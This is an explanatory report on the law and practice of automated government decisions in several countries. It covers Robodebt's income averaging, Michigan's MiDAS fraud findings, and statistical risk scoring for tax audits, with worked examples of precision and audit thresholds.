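Germany authorises automated tax decisions in advance and limits them by type of case. Since 2017, section 155(4) of its Fiscal Code has let tax offices make, correct and cancel assessments entirely by automated means, using the taxpayer's statements and information the offices already hold. They may not do this where there is a reason for an official to handle the case, for instance when the taxpayer has written something in the field of the return meant for raising such reasons.

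The taxpayer with the shared bank account could therefore write that half the interest belongs to a sister, and an official would have to look at the return. Section 103 gives British taxpayers no comparable right. But the field helps only people who know that their case is unusual, and someone who does not know what the bank reported will leave the field blank. German law partly remedies this by requiring tax offices to select some returns at random for a full check by officials, and by letting officials choose others themselves.

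For most other German authorities, the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a specific legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This rule reflects the practical difference between a wage earner's tax assessment and a disability claim.

China bars technology from making decisions alone when they burden the person affected. Under such a rule, software could pay a refund by itself but could not demand payment. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also gives people the right to refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their interests.

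### When a score is already the decision

In European Union law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. Tax offices rely on the third exception, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring tax evasion as something a law may authorise. Article 22 does not itself give a tax office any power to decide, so the office needs a tax statute that grants the power and contains the safeguards.

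In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan and sent the score to a lender, which turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court's ruling closed a gap in the woman's legal protection, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency could claim to have decided nothing. Many organisations had previously assumed that Article 22 did not apply to them as long as a person made the final decision.

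The judgment concerned a company that passed a score to another company for use in a contract. It could apply only by analogy to a score that a tax office's analysts pass to its auditors, and whether it does is unsettled. If it does, the taxpayer must also show that being selected for audit affects people as significantly as being refused a loan. A letter asking for one receipt probably doesn't, but a year-long investigation of a small business might. The analogy is stronger for a benefit agency whose staff stop payments whenever a score passes a threshold.

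In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make clear that a firm may call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Banks and insurers would gain the most, while tax offices would gain little because they would still need a law authorising the decision.

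Britain has already gone further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely reverses the starting point, so that an organisation may take significant decisions by automated means if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter regime survives for decisions based on sensitive data, which include health records. A computer that assesses a disability claim therefore still needs a specific justification, but one that assesses a wage earner usually does not. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation which arrangements qualify. (What makes a review meaningful in practice is a separate problem.)

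### Which offices the EU's AI Act reaches

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Those duties include keeping logs, arranging human oversight and, for public bodies, assessing the effect on fundamental rights. These duties now apply from December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which lists tasks rather than types of organisation.

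| Use | High-risk? | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Judging eligibility for essential benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Choosing tax returns for audit, or assessing tax | Generally no | Annex III does not list it |
| Deciding who gets a benefit that the tax office pays | Probably yes | The benefits entry covers public authorities in general |
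| Investigating tax crime | Possibly | The law-enforcement entries may apply |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III lists it, but exempts the detection of financial fraud |
| Ranking job applicants or deciding on dismissals | Yes | Annex III lists it |

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirms this result for tax by excluding AI that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement category. Recitals do not bind as articles do, but this one is consistent with the list. A benefit agency that scores claimants will therefore have duties under the Act that a tax office scoring the same people will not, even though both can demand money from them.

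An agency cannot avoid these duties just by calling its system an aid to staff. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare an assessment, but never those that profile people by automatically evaluating them from their personal data. The definition of AI leaves a wider gap because it excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A coded formula that wrongly reclaims benefits from thousands of people would therefore probably fall outside the Act.

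### Australia lets computers exercise discretion

Australia still authorises automated decisions statute by statute. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* notes that the Royal Commission into Robodebt called for a consistent legal framework. The department consulted the public on one between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (2026). In August, Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) still listed the framework among the government's priorities.

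Parliament did not wait for it before reforming the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill passed on 19 August 2026 and became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. iTnews reports that the bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which the official explanation defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The taxpayer in *Pintarich* lost his case because a state of mind was missing, whereas Parliament has provided for a computer to supply one under this scheme.

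The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the power more modestly, referring to "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". The scheme's agency may well intend to do no more than that at present, but its future managers could use the full legal power without further approval from Parliament. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate judgements on which people's most basic rights depend and make the resulting decisions harder to review.

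Amendments in July require the agency's head to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This gives disability groups time to learn about a system, but hardly enough to get it changed. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the August amendments, which do more for someone facing a debt. The agency must explain why the debt exists, give the participant 28 days to respond, and then give reasons if it decides to recover the money. The summary lists no new limit on what computers may decide.

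One of the August changes shows that deeming a decision to have been made can also protect people. If the agency fails to decide on a request to reassess a participant's support plan within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused. The participant can then appeal the refusal, even though nobody has considered the case.

In aged care, by contrast, senators have voted to limit automated decisions. iTnews reports that a tool, mandatory since November 2025, sets people's funding level from facts that human assessors collect. Assessors could not override it, even for people whose health had worsened, and the department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support professional judgement, not replace it, but the lower house had not yet passed the bill when iTnews reported.

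Express legal authority to automate decisions has not made Australian agencies open about using it. The country's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with this authority and found that only four disclosed automating decisions. None had published a policy on it. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making*.

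### Dismissal by software

An employer in California usually needs no statutory authority to dismiss someone, because either side can end most employment at any time. A firm therefore needs to know what the law forbids. In October 2025 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. A September 2026 law now covers dismissals that AI decides alone.

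The protection such a law gives a warehouse worker depends on what a manager must do before a dismissal counts as a human decision. If signing a list of names is enough, the firm can comply without changing anything. The European court's test in SCHUFA is harder to satisfy with a signature alone, because it depends on how strongly the person relied on the score.

### Questions to answer before launch

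The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's legislative drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, advises officials who want a new law of this kind. The note is not official policy, but it treats express legislative authority as a requirement for any system that makes a decision under legislation. Several of the questions below draw on the note. A lawyer should answer all the questions in writing before a system handles its first real case.

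1. **Which words give the power, and to whom?** If they name an officer, look for a provision that extends the power to a computer. If there is none, ask for legislation or keep an officer's decision in the process.
2. **Which steps call for an opinion, a belief or a discretion?** Go through the process step by step. Even a valid power can fail if the software applies fixed criteria where the law requires each case to be considered on its merits.
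3. **Does the power cover learned models as well as coded rules?** Section 103 may not.
4. **Whose decision is it in law?** The Australian guidance calls for a responsible person, identified by position or title, though it accepts that the agency itself may sometimes take that place.
5. **When does an output bind the office?** Include letters that staff produce from templates, and decide who reads them before they go out.
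6. **How closely do staff follow the score?** If they almost always do, European law may treat the score as the decision, and the safeguards must then apply from that point.
7. **Does the system use health data or other sensitive information?** This can remove a permission that would otherwise apply, as it does in Britain.
8. **Which other laws apply to the task?** A tax office that also pays benefits may need different answers for two systems built on the same data.
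9. **What must the office publish or tell people, and by what date?** Check the duty to give reasons separately, because a system that keeps no record of them cannot produce them later.
10. **Can a person appeal against the output, and can an official replace it?** If so, establish whether the replacement is itself open to appeal.
11. **What happens to past cases if a court finds that the power was missing?** HMRC obtained a retrospective law. Robodebt also lacked a legal basis, and there the government had to repay the money, so the office should know before launch whether it could trace and refund everyone affected.

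## Turning mismatched records into a demand for money

An office with the legal power to demand money still has to establish that the person owes it. Data matching shows only that two figures differ, such as the 900 in interest that a bank reported and the 450 that the taxpayer declared. To justify a demand, the office has to link the records to the right person, check that they measure the same thing over the same period, look for innocent explanations, ask the person about the difference, and only then decide. Each step takes staff time, and the software will print a demand even if the office skips some of them.

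### Five steps, and how an office skips them

Linking records goes wrong when two people share a name and date of birth, or when one person appears under an old surname. The risk is small if both bodies hold the same tax number. If they don't, the software has to accept near matches, and somebody has to decide how close a match must be. An office that treats every link as certain skips that decision. Checking a few hundred links by hand before sending any letters would show how many are wrong.

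It is easier to overlook whether two records measure the same thing over the same period, because both can be correct and still not be comparable. One may show pay before deductions and the other pay after them, or one may cover a year and the other a fortnight. A programmer can divide a yearly figure into fortnightly amounts, but the result is an average that can be mistaken for what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

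The office can list common innocent explanations in advance, such as a shared account, a job that ended before the claim began, or holiday pay that arrived after the last day of work. Staff can look for these in records the office already holds. If they don't, the person who gets the letter has to find the explanation alone, and may not know which records the office compared.

A letter asking someone to explain a mismatch may go unanswered because nobody lives at the address. The office can then skip the decision and treat the original mismatch as the finding, even though it has no better evidence than when the software flagged it.

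### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above 150 that the claimant earns in the same fortnight. The worker correctly declares no earnings while claiming and is entitled to the full 600. The tax office's record shows only that an employer paid 26,000 dollars that year. Averaging spreads that sum over all 26 fortnights.

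| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | 600 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | 175 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 425 |

The averaged earnings exceed 150 dollars by 850 dollars each fortnight, and the apparent overpayment is half of that excess, or 425 dollars. Over 13 fortnights it comes to 5,525 dollars, and the worker owes none of it.

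Suppose a second worker earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, but claimed benefits for the last 13 fortnights and declared no earnings. This worker does owe 5,525 dollars. Both workers have the same yearly total, claim and declaration of no earnings, so no calculation from those records can tell them apart. The date the first worker's job ended would be enough to distinguish them.

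Averaging can also miss real debts. Someone who earns 300 dollars in one fortnight, does not report it, and earns nothing in the next was overpaid 75 dollars, but the average is 150 dollars a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit. The method is reliable only when earnings are steady, which is seldom the case for people who move on and off benefits. A yearly total is therefore a poor basis for calculating a debt, though it is a good reason to ask someone about their earnings.

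### Robodebt removes the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts this way. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit agency Centrelink, had for years compared what recipients declared with what employers reported to the tax office. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), it picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer then checked each file and made enquiries.

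The new scheme dropped that routine check. It began with pilots in 2015, moved to an online platform in September 2016 and ran until November 2019, looking for overpayments as far back as 2010–11. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach described how the scheme worked. The system spread income from tax records evenly over a period (26 fortnights for a full year) and compared the result with what the person had reported. If they differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not supply enough information, the department declared a debt.

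This moved the burden of proof from the officer, who previously had to find evidence of an overpayment, to the recipient, who now had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from a job that had ended five years earlier. The department collected by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville of Melbourne lost $11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026).

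The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about $4,070 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Almost nine in ten paid something, so the right to dispute a debt can have protected only a minority before they paid. Some of these people had been overpaid, and when the department recalculated their debts properly, some owed at least as much as they had paid. But the department could not have identified them from income averages.

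### Warnings and rulings that changed nothing

The Department of Social Services, which handled benefit policy, had seen the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that the statute required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the proposal would need legislation, and Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that they should work on it.

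By 3 March, a draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It left out averaging and claimed that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Saving that much depended on raising a large number of debts, which made having an officer check each file look like an obstacle.

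When people appealed their debts, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in many cases, but each ruling dealt with one person's debt and the department kept using the method for everybody else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the benefit agency set up a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings.

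The Commission concluded that Robodebt's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, used recipients' information in the media in a way that discouraged criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. A senior official misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme that year. The scheme ran for almost three more years, ending after a class action and a Federal Court finding in late 2019 that it was unlawful. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

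### The inquiry's findings, and what followed for officials

Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report in July 2023, with 57 recommendations. She found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. She also found that Morrison knew the proposal still relied on averaging, did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared within weeks, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reproduces part of her preface. The preface describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal foundation. It also lists the bodies that failed to hinder the scheme, including the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal.

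The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate in 2024, arguing that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that it could not impose sanctions itself, according to Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It opened an investigation in April 2025.

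In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

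They cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that they blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice the misleading advice. This does not contradict Holmes, who asked whether Morrison had met his responsibilities as a minister, not whether he was corrupt. But it makes the official consequences look small compared with the harm.

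### Compensation up to 2026

The first class action settlement, in 2021, was worth $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents, which two recipients used to reopen the case so they could claim misfeasance in public office. This civil wrong requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and harmful, or was recklessly indifferent to both. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Compensation accounts for $475 million, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

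Most people whose money the government took for an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. People who paid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone in either group can ask for an individual assessment and receive up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness, but those payments may not finish until July 2028. Relatives who became ill after a death that a debt contributed to can also claim. The judge noted many documented deaths connected with the scheme.

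People who answered the department's letter with their own income figures get nothing from the settlement if the department then based the debt on those figures. The judge considered this fair because their debts were not calculated from averaged income. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance, though Justice Beach thought the claim was stronger from 2017 onward, when the problems were well known.

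### Michigan turns silence into fraud

Unanswered letters, which led to debts under Robodebt, led to findings of intentional fraud in Michigan. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*, issued in December 2020, describes the process. When employers' records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS issued a questionnaire, and the claimant had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. A claimant who did not reply in time was deemed by default to have "knowingly and intentionally" misled the agency.

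Claimants who replied could still receive the same finding if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The program could not assess intent. The agency added a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, then took claimants' tax refunds and part of their wages.

Michigan's agency also averaged wages, spreading the quarterly totals that employers reported over the weeks of the quarter. If someone had earned wages in a quarter but reported none for any week of it, MiDAS found fraud, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). A person who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no wages when claiming benefits in February would fit that description.

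Many questionnaires never reached anyone. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that some questionnaires went to the dormant online accounts of people who had stopped claiming, and that others were never sent. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014 and a year later demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of its emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer claiming.

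The software completed fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. She had moved house, and several of the agency's letters came back undelivered while it collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong amount but said it was a mistake, and she later signed a judgment admitting fraud. The agency took her money without first finding out whether she had made a mistake or committed fraud.

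### How often MiDAS was wrong

| Cases | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings that people appealed | 8 per cent upheld | State auditor, February 2016 |
| 22,427 findings, mostly or wholly automated | 20,965 not fraud (93 per cent) | Agency's review with the US Department of Labor, 2016 |
| 14,454 findings, with some human involvement | 6,872 overturned (47.5 per cent) | Agency, May 2017 |
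| More than 62,000 penalty cases without an appeal | About 44,000 reversed (70 per cent) | Agency, August 2017 |

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) converts the auditor's figure into a 92 per cent error rate, but that figure covers only people who appealed, who probably had better cases than most. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) breaks down the better-known 93 per cent, which comes from the agency's own review and covers fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the figure for August 2017, which is the widest count.

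A reversal does not prove that the claimant had been paid correctly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that 72 per cent of the reversals up to then involved wages averaged over a quarter. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't, so some of those claimants may have cheated. Reversal rates measure how often the agency had accused people without adequate evidence, which is the relevant failure for an accusation of fraud.

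Of these figures, the 47.5 per cent most strongly suggests that having a person in the process is not enough. These cases had some human involvement, but when staff made the fraud findings, they followed the same logic trees as the software, including the rule that a failure to respond meant fraud.

### Who lost in court

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision that MiDAS recommended. But it also advised averaging earnings when nobody supplied better figures, and wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who directed policy at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees. The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that there were too many. The next month a federal official told its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the agency had to investigate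 fully and give the accused person a chance to rebut the allegation before every fraud finding. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

One lawsuit ended when the agency agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In a second case, Bauserman, the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek money for the breach of their rights, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were sharing the settlement, far fewer than the agency had wrongly accused. This was partly because the court had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected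 money on or after 9 March 2015.

In June 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted the supervisors, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. By then only four claimants remained in the case, and none of them had lost a benefit that the state was still paying. They had received notices giving them 30 days to protest, and the state took their money months or years later. The judges held that no earlier case clearly made this unlawful. They did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

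### Ask first or stop payment first

American courts apply stricter rules to stopping a current benefit than to collecting an old debt. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ends welfare payments, because the recipient may have nothing else to live on.

In a hypothetical case, an agency flags 1,000 people who each receive 600 dollars a fortnight. Of these, 300 are receiving 425 dollars too much and 700 are receiving the right amount, and an inquiry takes two fortnights. If the agency keeps paying while it inquires, it overpays 255,000 dollars, some of which it can recover later. If it stops payment first, it withholds 840,000 dollars from the 700 people receiving the right amount, and though it can pay them back, they may already have missed a rent payment.

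A short hold on a payment makes sense if the money would be impossible to recover, for example when someone has stolen a claimant's identity or is about to receive a large false refund, provided that a person looks at the case within days. Agencies can also check too little. Bridge Michigan reported that the Michigan agency cut oversight in 2020, during the pandemic, which led to improper payments. Britain's tax authority chose to suspend payments first when it matched travel records with child benefit records.

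An agency pursuing an old debt has no continuing overpayment to stop. Robodebt reached back to 2010–11 and MiDAS examined claims that had long since ended, so another month of inquiry would have cost the agencies almost nothing. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian agency not begin or continue recovering a debt while a person disputes it, unless a statute expressly allows recovery.

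### What the letter must contain

A useful letter to the first worker in the averaging example might read: "Your employer reported paying you 26,000 dollars last year. You told us that you earned nothing from January to June, while we were paying you 600 dollars a fortnight. Both can be true if your job ended before January. When did it end?" The rest of the page would give the amount the worker might have to repay, the evidence that would settle the matter, the deadline, a telephone number that a person answers, and what the office will do if the worker doesn't reply.

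In its Robodebt letters, the department referred to a difference between two income figures and asked people to confirm or update their income. An honest worker could confirm the yearly total, because it was correct, without realising that the department intended to divide it by 26.

Michigan's older questionnaire gave some facts about the allegation and warned that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. The agency removed the facts and the warning when it designed a new form for MiDAS, even though CSG had advised it to make the form clearer. The agency then sent claimants two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but neither explained why it thought the claimant had acted on purpose or mentioned that people with a good reason could appeal late.

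Leaving out the innocent explanation mainly hurts people who have a true answer and don't realise that it matters. Some investigators will object that including it teaches dishonest people what to write. It does, but the office can ask for a final payslip or check the date with the employer.

### What silence may mean

A person may fail to reply because they are guilty, ill, unable to find their payslips, or suspicious that the letter is a scam, or because it went to an old address. Suppose that an office writes to 1,000 people, of whom 300 owe money. If 70 per cent of those who owe and 40 per cent of those who don't fail to reply, the office hears nothing from 210 debtors and 280 others. The share who owe money is therefore 43 per cent among those who don't reply, compared with 30 per cent among everyone who was sent a letter. If the office sent a demand to everyone who didn't reply, most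 of the demands would be wrong, and none of this is evidence of intent.

An office cannot drop every case in which nobody answers, because people could then avoid any debt by ignoring their post. If someone doesn't reply, the office should be able to decide on the evidence it already has, but it should not treat silence as a substitute for missing evidence. If the employer's payroll shows wages in the same fortnights as the benefit, the office can calculate the debt without a reply. If it holds only a yearly total, it has to ask the employer, try another way of reaching the person, or close the case. If a letter comes back undelivered, the office should treat the person as not having been asked. It should not add a fraud penalty to any debt decided without a reply, and it should reopen the case if the person later provides payslips.

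The people least able to respond are also the most likely to have had irregular work and frequent moves. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme pointed to recipients who move around, lack access to technology or live in remote areas, and recommended a choice of online, telephone and face-to-face contact. It also said the agency should record anything that limits a person's capacity to respond, and stop the markers that identify vulnerable people from expiring automatically. Former claimants need these markers as much as current claimants do, because the agency may pursue debts that are five years old.

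Unlike the 2021 settlement, Australia's second settlement required people to register for their money. The Federal Court of Australia warned in its *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) that anyone who failed to register by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to claim, though the judge later accepted people who registered by 15 May. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered by the time he approved the settlement, compared with the 433,000 against whom the government had raised unlawful debts. One objector told the court that many of those affected were vulnerable and unlikely to realise that they now had to act. Any leftover compensation goes back to the government.

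## Scoring cases and choosing whom to audit

Data matching catches only errors that conflict with somebody else's records. If a plumber leaves cash jobs off a tax return, no bank or employer has reported the money, so the tax office has nothing to compare the return with. To find such returns, tax offices use risk scores based on everything else they have on file.

### How a model learns to rank returns

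The office first decides what the model should predict (the target), such as whether an audit would find more than 1,000 in unpaid tax, or how much it would find. Analysts then train the model on past audits, using features such as income, trade and location, and test it on audited returns they held back. If the model does well enough, they run it on this year's returns.

In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues built a model of this kind from the returns of Italian sole traders. They trained it on 161,940 audited returns and tested it on 40,553 others, using about 250 features. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. Each tree sorts returns into smaller and smaller groups by features such as turnover. On the test returns, the model explained only 13 per cent of the variation in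 evasion, so its estimate for any one trader could be far out. But when the researchers grouped returns by predicted evasion, the average prediction in each group was close to the average evasion auditors had found. A model like this can be accurate enough to rank returns but much too weak to establish what one person owes.

Past audits are hard to learn from because the tax office knows the outcome only for returns that someone chose to examine, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If auditors have examined hundreds of restaurants and hardly any dentists, the model has little basis for scoring dentists. Auditing randomly chosen returns avoids the problem, but it takes up staff time on returns that are mostly correct.

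The recorded results can also be wrong. If an office counts every unanswered letter as a confirmed error, the model will learn to pick out people who don't answer letters.

The tax office may reserve places on the final list for particular groups instead of strictly following the ranking. IRS policy is to select enough returns from every class of taxpayer, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Selecting by score alone might leave some classes out altogether.

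### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an office receives 1,000,000 returns and 2 per cent of them are seriously wrong. Its model flags 90 per cent of the wrong returns and 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| All others | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged returns contain a serious error, a precision of 27 per cent. Correct returns outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than the wrong returns do. The model is still useful, because more than one in four flagged returns contains a serious error, compared with one in fifty returns picked at random.

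A supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 949,000 of the million returns correctly. But a model that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate. Managers should therefore ask for the precision and the number of missed cases, and which population the supplier measured them on. If 20 per cent of returns were wrong, as might be true of a group of cash businesses, the same detection rates would give a precision of 82 per cent. An office that bought the model because of that figure and used it on wage earners would get a much lower precision, because fewer of their returns are wrong.

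### Setting the threshold

The next table shows how the results might change if the office moved the threshold, the score above which it flags a return, without changing the model. It assumes that a first check takes an hour and that an official has 1,500 hours a year for checks.

| Threshold | Flags | Wrong returns caught | Wrong returns missed | False positives | Precision | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
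| Very high | 7,960 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 1,960 | 75% | 5 |
| High | 21,800 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 9,800 | 55% | 15 |
| Medium | 67,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 45 |
| Low | 166,400 | 19,400 | 600 | 147,000 | 12% | 111 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low adds 99,400 flags and catches 1,400 more wrong returns. That is about one wrong return per 71 added flags, a lower rate than picking returns at random from the whole million would give. Raising the threshold from medium to high spares 39,200 people a needless check but misses another 6,000 wrong returns.

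The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed error costs 3,000 in tax and a false positive costs the office and the taxpayer 200 between them, mistakes cost 15.8 million at the medium threshold and 26 million at the high one. If the office also holds back refunds during the check, a false positive might cost 1,000. Mistakes then cost 55 million at the medium threshold and 33.8 million at the high one, so the office should flag far fewer people with the same model. *Optimizing Tax Administration Policies with Machine Learning* (2020) formalises this comparison. It measures how much a model's prediction errors reduce social welfare compared with an ideal policy free of those errors, and applies the measure to the returns of Italian sole proprietors and self-employed people.

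A data scientist can produce the table, but has no authority to decide how many honest taxpayers the office may trouble to catch one more wrong return. A named manager should make that choice, record the reasons and revisit it when circumstances change. Otherwise, the budget will determine the outcome by default. For example, if the office cuts its checking staff from 45 to 15 and nobody raises the threshold, each official will have twenty minutes per case instead of an hour.

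The IRS judges its selection partly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any change to the return. This is roughly the share of false positives among audited returns. According to TIGTA, IRS managers warn that the rate for recent years may fall as longer audits finish, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. An office could also make its selection look better by concentrating on small errors that are easy to prove, which would lower the rate but leave larger sums uncollected.

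### Which errors to look for

A model that accurately predicts a badly chosen target can still send auditors to the wrong people. The best evidence of this comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to low- and middle-income workers that is largest for those with children.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers by two methods, one likely to understate it and the other to overstate it. Records of about 2.5 million North Carolina voters, many of whom had reported their race, supported treating the two results as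 lower and upper bounds. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of everyone else.

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Most of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants. Prejudice among officials is an unlikely cause, because software selects most of these returns and does not use race as an input. Larger underpayments by Black claimants do not explain the gap either, since the IRS audited them at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

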